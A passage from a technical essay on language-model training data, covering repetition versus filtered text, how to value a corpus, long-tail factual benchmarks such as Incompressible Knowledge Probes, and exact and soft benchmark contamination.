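The laws above assume that fresh text is as good as the text it would replace, but developers often have to choose between repeating good text and adding worse text. Fang and colleagues compared RefinedWeb with DCLM-baseline, which keeps only the tenth of RefinedWeb's documents that a quality classifier scored highest. For the same number of training tokens, ten epochs of DCLM-baseline gave better results on 22 tasks than one epoch of RefinedWeb. The advantage held across a wide range of computation budgets.

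The result depended on changing the weight decay. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, so a ten-epoch run used only about two unique tokens per parameter. The table gives their scores on DCLM-baseline.

| Epochs | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
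| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

At ten epochs, doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the performance lost to repetition. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay roughly with the square root of the number of epochs. Their starting value, 0.0316, was much lower than the other teams', so the multiples are more informative than the absolute settings.

The filtered tenth may not always be the better corpus. Fang and colleagues expect that if text were much scarcer relative to computation, a few epochs of RefinedWeb would beat a very large number of epochs of DCLM-baseline. They cite Goyal and colleagues, who found that the best filter for image-text models becomes looser as computation grows.

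The average score on 22 tasks is also a poor measure of performance on the tail. The discarded nine-tenths of RefinedWeb probably include the only pages that state many rare facts, and a model can't learn those facts from the remaining tenth, however many epochs it trains for. Repeating every document ten times also increases the risk of verbatim memorization. The experiment is strong evidence that quality can outweigh uniqueness for general ability, but it doesn't show which corpus contains more knowledge.

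### Is a corpus worth its unique content?

Raw token counts overstate the value of a corpus full of copies, and there is a fairly strong case for valuing a corpus by its unique content instead. A copy contains nothing that the original lacks, and a buyer who wants more copies can make them for free. In the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, effective data is also exactly proportional to the number of unique tokens, $U$, at any given number of epochs. If two corpora are of the same kind and quality, and the model and training are the same, the one with more unique tokens should be worth more.

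Without those conditions, the argument fails. A trillion random strings of letters would almost all be unique, but a model could learn nothing useful from them. In Dębowski's terms, they contain only information that never becomes more predictable, however much of it a reader sees. Real crawls contain many pages of shuffled keywords, which are a less extreme example. If "content" is meant to exclude junk, then the claim is that a corpus is worth its useful unique content, and the main difficulty is deciding what is useful. Kazdan and colleagues' effective count, $K_{\text{eff}}$, has the same limitation because it discounts repeated content without measuring its quality.

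Even among useful pages, repeating a good one can be worth more than adding a poorer one. If the second epoch is worth 0.87 as much as fresh text, the lowest value Chai and Xiong measured, repeating a page is better than adding a new one if the repeated page is at least 15% more useful. With $R^{*}$ at 15, text repeated for a tenth epoch must be about 1.8 times as useful as new text, and text repeated for a sixteenth must be 2.6 times as useful. Once further repetition raises the loss, no advantage in quality can justify it. These figures rest on a rough approximation of usefulness as a simple multiplier, but they show how Fang and colleagues' result and their warning about scarce text can both be right.

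The number of copies of a page is a clue to its quality, and a buyer can't recover that number if the seller removes duplicates without keeping the counts.

A collection's value to a buyer also depends on what the buyer already has. Suppose a newspaper archive contains 10 billion unique tokens, of which 8 billion are already in a developer's web crawl. The archive adds only 2 billion tokens for that developer, but 10 billion for someone who has none of it. If two archives consist mostly of the same agency stories, either one is valuable alone, but the second adds little once a developer has bought the first. The values of separate collections therefore can't be added together. Common Corpus could be worth a good deal to a developer who already has FineWeb, since it overlaps little with FineWeb's largest sites.

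Completely new text also adds less to a large corpus than to a small one. In a scaling law with a data term of $B D^{-\beta}$, the gain from one more token is proportional to $D^{-(\beta+1)}$. The single-epoch runs of Chai and Xiong give a $\beta$ of about 0.19, and those of Lovelace and colleagues about 0.43. A buyer with ten times as much text would therefore gain only 1/15 to 1/27 as much from each new token of the same kind. Text of a different kind may be worth more. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding program code to a limited amount of English could double the effective data, even when they tested only on natural language.

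New text can also replace repeated text, so what a buyer should pay for it depends partly on how many times they would otherwise repeat their existing data. Replacing the second epoch of a corpus with new text of equal quality gains a developer little, because the repeated text is worth nearly as much. Replacing the sixteenth epoch gains far more. The same archive could therefore be a minor convenience for a company with a huge crawl but essential for a team working in Basque.

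Overlap between two collections can be useful if the second repeats rare facts often enough for a model to learn them, even though it would add almost nothing if judged by unique content.

The most direct way to value a collection is to train one model with it and another without it, then compare them. The result depends on the test used. A collection of documents in a small language might barely change the average loss on English web pages while providing most of what a model knows about that language.

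## How rare and duplicated items distort evaluation

The choice of test also affects how models rank. Most tests report a single average score, which can hide poor performance on rare items. Copies of the test questions in the training data can inflate that score.

### Averages over common and rare items

Suppose 80% of a test's questions are about common items, 15% about moderately common ones and 5% about rare ones. Model A answers 95%, 60% and 10% of these correctly, respectively. The table compares it with an improved version that gets twice as many of the rare-item questions right, and with Model B, which gets hardly any of them right.

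| | Share of questions | Model A | Model A, improved | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 80% | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Middling | 15% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Rare | 5% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Average over questions | | 85.5% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Average over groups | | 55.0% | 58.3% | 52.7% |

Doubling accuracy on rare items raises the average over questions by only half a point, about as much as raising accuracy on common items from 95% to 95.6%. Model B has a higher average than the original Model A because its one-point lead on common questions outweighs its eight-point deficit on rare ones.

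The average over questions estimates how often a user will get a right answer, if users ask about common and rare items in the same proportions as the test. It is the better guide for someone choosing a model for everyday questions. The average over groups is more useful for comparing how far models' knowledge extends into the tail, but it doesn't predict a typical user's success rate, and it depends on how the test maker divides the questions. Splitting the rare questions into two groups, each with 10% accuracy, would reduce Model A's average over groups from 55% to 44% even if its answers stayed the same. If a test reports accuracy for each group, readers can choose their own weights.

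Each group also needs enough questions. In a test of 1,000 questions with these proportions, only 50 concern rare items, and Model A gets about five of them right. The standard error, or typical random error, is about 4 points for the rare group and 1 point for the whole test, so a half-point gain is too small to detect. If each group had a third of the questions, the standard error for rare items would fall below 2 points.

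Held-out loss is an average too, and common patterns supply most of its tokens. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, looked for what it hides. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its output as an artificial language, in which they could calculate the probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others. The error for a sentence $x$ is

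$$\text{error}(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_L(x)$$

where $p_L$ is the true probability and $p_M$ is the new model's estimate.

The new models gave the test sentences too little probability on average, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sentences. Any imperfect model will underestimate the probability of sentences from the language on average, so the trend with rarity is more informative than the shortfall itself. Rare sentences also tend to be long, however, and errors that add up over their tokens could explain part of the trend. Some of the missing probability had gone to garbled text. When LeBrun and colleagues randomly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens, the models gave the heavily altered sentences too much probability. Training on up to 30 million fresh sentences reduced the shortfall, but the improvement eventually levelled off.

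These models were tiny by current standards, and the artificial language probably had less structure than English. The experiment still clearly shows that an average loss can hide systematic errors in the tail. Later researchers built tests that examine the tail directly.

### Ways to grade questions by rarity

The most direct way to grade test items by rarity is to count how often each one occurs in the model's own training text. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) did this for words. They used models from the BabyLM challenge, whose training sets of 10 million or 100 million words are closer in size to what a child hears. They sorted nouns and verbs by how often they occurred, from once to more than 512 times, and had a large model write sentences with them. In one subtask, they swapped two equally frequent words, so that "The cat is sleeping on the mat" became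 "The boat is sleeping on the mat". A model is right if it gives the original sentence a higher probability, and guessing would score 50%.

Average accuracy over three subtasks was 21 points lower for the rarest words than for the most common ones in models trained on 10 million words, and 16 points lower in models trained on 100 million. The drop was about 30 points in the swaps that tested meaning. Accuracy on grammatical agreement depended much less on word frequency.

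Models also differed more on rare words. In the meaning test for the larger corpus, the gap between the best and worst models was 3.8 times as wide for the rarest words as for the most common. A test that uses mainly common words can therefore make models look more alike than they are. Accuracy was above chance even for words that occurred only once, perhaps because their pieces also appear in familiar words. All 16 models were small, so these effects may differ in size in current models.

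Developers rarely publish their training data, so most test makers need some other sign of rarity. *In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) used the probability that a language model assigns to a statement. For example, the inference that an organization with a branch in the Great Lakes Region has an office in North America is in the head, while the same inference about Chile's Tarapacá Region and South America is in the tail. GPT-4 was 21% worse, in relative terms, at identifying false statements in the tail than in the head, while people did about equally well on both. But the method is partly circular, because it selects statements to which one language model assigns low probability, and other language models will probably also do poorly on them, whether or not the facts are rare in any corpus.

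### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) sorts 1,400 questions into seven difficulty tiers of 200, based on which models can answer them. Most concern facts that a model can't work out, such as the year a museum opened or the research field of an obscure computer scientist. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. The harder ones come from Wikidata and research databases, because a model can't write reliable questions about facts it doesn't know.

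Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found in *Physics of Language Models* that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. A model therefore needs a minimum number of parameters to store a given number of arbitrary facts, and the test uses this to estimate the size of models whose developers don't disclose it.

Six reference models, ranging from a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, define the tiers. For instance, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The final score is the unweighted average of the scores on the seven tiers. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the final score rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores. The gain varied widely by tier.

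| Tier | Points gained from ten times the parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 (best-known facts) | 7 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 28 |
| 4 | 30 |
| 5 | 22 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2 |

Gains are largest in the middle tiers, which fits an S-shaped curve of recall against frequency. The 15.9-point gain is the average of this column, so how much scale seems to help depends on the mix of questions. A test made up of the two easiest tiers would show a gain of about 11 points, and one made up of the most obscure facts would show about 2.

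Li also tested whether newer models store more facts than older ones of the same size, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Scores rose by only 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. SimpleQA, another test of facts, also showed almost no trend, though only ten models had published scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that require reasoning, models of a given size improved by about 2 points a month. Better training methods have evidently improved reasoning at a given model size without adding much factual knowledge.

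The evidence doesn't rule out slow progress on facts. The top of the interval is 4 points a year, about the gain from having 1.8 times as many parameters. In some model families, newer versions more often decline to answer, which could hide an improvement because a refusal counts as a wrong answer on the test.

Refusals are the test's most serious weakness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51%. But Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, up from 15% for the older model, so caution probably explains most of the drop. Inferring size directly from the scores would make Claude Opus 4.8 less than a fifth the size of Opus 4.6. Size estimates for cautious models are therefore best treated as minimums.

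An earlier version of the test deducted points for wrong answers, so wrong guesses cancelled out correct answers and every model seemed to score about zero in the seventh tier. Without the deduction, the median model gets about 8% of that tier right and the best models up to 28%. Li revised the test after Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) reported in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* that the published scoring method did not match the code, and that estimates for the largest models were sensitive to the size of the deduction. A comment on their post suggests that developers may see little commercial value in training on very obscure facts, in which case the test would underestimate the size of their models.

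Even with the new scoring, the estimates are rough. The 90% band extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so for GPT-5.5, estimated at 4.7 trillion parameters, it runs from 1.5 to 15 trillion. That estimate also extrapolates the line beyond almost all of the open models, with only two points above a trillion parameters.

The choice of questions somewhat favours the conclusion that larger models know more. About 15% of candidate questions were dropped because a smaller reference model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. This removes ambiguous questions, but also evidence against the conclusion. The bias should be weaker for the 88 open models that were not used in the selection. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5. The results above exclude 89 questions that a separate check found to be defective,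 mostly because two people or places shared a name.

The answers also show that an item's popularity is a poor measure of how hard questions about it are. For items with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure items, the gap was only 4 points. Text about a famous bridge nearly always includes its name but seldom the year it opened.

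### Questions with more than one answer

Most factual tests accept only one answer, which can hide a different kind of gap. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test called ElephantBench from web pages that a quality filter had rejected. They searched for pairs of pages that disagreed about a fact and kept 1,094 questions for which independent sources supported both answers. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27.

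Kimi K3, the best of 32 models, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions, only one to 45.3%, and neither to 2.4%. It would have scored almost 98% on a test that accepted either answer.

Pan and colleagues then counted the documents in their corpus that supported each answer. Models failed less often when the more common answer had more support, and were more likely to give both answers when the less common one had more support. This fits the link between frequency and recall, but it is only a correlation, and the corpus may differ from the models' training data.

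These facts may not be rare. A rejected page can be about a very famous person, and the leading models failed completely on only 2% to 3% of questions. An answer with two sources can also be a mistake that spread, so a model that omits it is not always worse.

### Exact and soft contamination

A test can also overstate a model's ability if the model has trained on the questions. This contamination is exact if the training data contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. Held-out text has the same problem. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, roughly 6% of test documents were at least half copied.

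Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 on new text and 0.5 on text it has memorized. If 6% of the held-out text is memorized, the average loss is 2.85, which understates the loss on new text by 5%. Repetition raised the loss by 1% to 4% in Chudnovsky and colleagues' worst cases, so copies in the held-out text could hide the damage that copies do in training. Small trial runs can also miss this damage.

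Developers usually search their training data for test questions and remove the matches. But *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

Soft contamination occurs when the training data contains an equivalent of a test item in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as equivalent if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This definition is broader than the usual idea of a semantic duplicate because it includes more general problems that the same method solves.

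Researchers searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of its later training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used an embedding model to find the examples closest to each test item and a language model to judge whether those examples were equivalent to it. Every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, had at least one equivalent, as did 76% of the competition programming problems in CodeForces.

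The MBPP result is easy to believe. One of its problems asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have had to write. In a random sample of the closest matches, 40% were equivalents, far too many to be mistakes by the judging model. The CodeForces figure is less certain. If the judge wrongly accepted just 1% of non-matching pairs, 63% of the problems would have at least one false match among 100 candidates. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which makes false matches less likely. Other errors lowered the count, since the first model missed some true matches and most of the pretraining text was not searched.

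Spiesberger and colleagues then applied published filters to the equivalents they had found.

| Filter | Removed, CodeForces | Removed, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50 matching characters (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13 matching words (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's procedure | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The filters look mainly for shared wording, so they miss equivalents that are worded differently, just as MinHash misses translations. A cut-off based on embeddings would catch more of them but would also delete text that isn't contaminated. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.8, 15% to 40% were not equivalents.

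### What training on equivalents does

An equivalent of a test item in the training data matters only if it changes the score. Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on copies or equivalents of one half, and tested it on both halves. They also paired each benchmark with a control, a different test on a related subject. If scores rise on the unseen half but not on the control, they call this shallow generalization.

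| Benchmark | Score before | Unseen half, after exact copies | Unseen half, after equivalents | Control, before and after equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66% | 87% | 86–88% | 28%, then 28–30% |
| ZebraLogic | 37% | 43% | 28–37% | 50%, then 49–51% |
| MBPP | 46% | 49% | 54% | 55%, then 67% |

On MuSR, the model improved by at least 20 points on problems it had never seen in any form. It had probably learned how to approach this type of problem, since memorizing answers would not have helped. On MBPP, training on exact copies of some problems raised the score on those problems from 46% to 63% but hardly helped with the others, while training on equivalents of those problems helped with both.

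Training on the most similar texts that weren't equivalents changed the MuSR score by less than 3 points. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that a shared topic is not enough to produce the gain. The MuSR result is weak evidence for this, because even the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4. The MBPP result is more convincing, because the texts used there were much more similar and still added only about 2 points.

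Problems equivalent to benchmark items make up a small part of ordinary training data. Among the closest matches to MBPP problems, drawn from the top 0.1% of the training data by similarity, 40% were equivalents. The researchers therefore estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are equivalent to any given MBPP problem. To test the effect of equivalents at that rate, they made four for each of 125 MuSR problems and put them in a set of 10,000 training examples. After ten epochs, Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B each scored 11.4 points higher on another 125 problems than after training on clean data, and Qwen3-8B scored 9.9 points higher.

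The rate is natural for MBPP, but the search found no equivalents of MuSR problems in Olmo 3's later training data or in the pretraining sample. All 125 problems received equivalents at once, so these made up 5% of the training set. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from a decline in the model trained on clean data, which fell from 57% after five epochs to 51% after ten. Compared with the 57% score, contamination added only about 5 points. The two Qwen models provide stronger evidence because their clean versions did not decline in this way and contamination still added about 10 points or more.

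### From soft contamination to shallow generalization

The argument that benchmarks test shallow generalization has four steps:

1. Training data contains equivalents of many test problems.
2. Standard filters leave nearly all of them in place.
3. Training on equivalents of some problems raises scores on other problems in the same benchmark.
4. Scores on related benchmarks stay the same, so the gain reflects familiarity with one type of problem more than the general ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.

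No single benchmark in the study supports the whole argument. MBPP problems have many equivalents in the training data, and training on them improved performance on unseen MBPP problems. But it also raised the score on HumanEval, another Python test, by 12 points, which looks like a broader improvement in programming. Gains on MuSR were narrow, but the search found no natural equivalents of its problems. Training on equivalents of ZebraLogic problems didn't raise scores at all, and the training experiments left out CodeForces. Combining these results into one argument requires assuming that the narrow gains seen on MuSR would also appear where natural contamination is common.

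Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that the controls are also weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on MuSR's control, a set of detective puzzles on which guessing would score about 24%. A test that hard could easily miss a modest improvement in reasoning, and Qwen3-8B improved somewhat on it after training on contaminated data. ZebraLogic's control consists of science questions, so an unchanged score on it is poor evidence that logical reasoning didn't improve.

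Fine-tuning is also an imperfect substitute for pretraining. In the split-half experiments, the models trained on worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5 shortly before the test. In pretraining, equivalents are scattered among trillions of other tokens and may lack a clear solution, so they could have less effect. But developers now deliberately produce large amounts of rephrased text, which could make soft contamination more common than it is in Olmo 3's data. Determining which effect is larger would require pretraining runs with and without the equivalents.

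Outsiders can't search the training data of closed models, so they have to look for contamination indirectly. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had several copies of a model rewrite a question while deleting information and adding noise, then had another copy answer from the combined rewrites. Models often did better this way than with one faithful restatement, which the researchers attribute to memorization of the test. But several damaged versions can together supply what one restatement left out, and the experiment used only 100 questions, so it is weak evidence of contamination in any particular model. Even without this evidence, two equal scores can deserve different levels of confidence.

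### Is learning a common type of problem a fault?

Developers may reasonably want their models to train on every common type of task. If programmers often need to flatten a list, a model that has learned from many such functions is useful to them, and its MBPP score is a fair guide to how well it will do. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this objection, but reply that developers should then say openly that training and test problems overlap, and that skill at familiar types of problem may not be the same as skill at new ones. They also warn that their results do not debunk language models, since the gains are real, though partly shallow.

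Soft contamination therefore does the most harm to conclusions about unfamiliar problems. A benchmark of common problem types, like the common questions in the opening example, can predict everyday performance well but provide little information about performance on the rarer problems users may bring.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend regularly replacing test questions and reporting a control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. New questions prevent exact contamination, but on tests like MuSR, where scores rose on problems the models had never seen, new questions of the same type could still give inflated results.

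Replacing test questions works better when they test arbitrary facts, because knowing when one museum opened doesn't help a model work out when another did. Li estimates that the procedure behind Incompressible Knowledge Probes can generate a new set of questions about different people and places in a few hours. Such a test is still valid if the training data restates the tested facts, because that is how a model is supposed to learn them.
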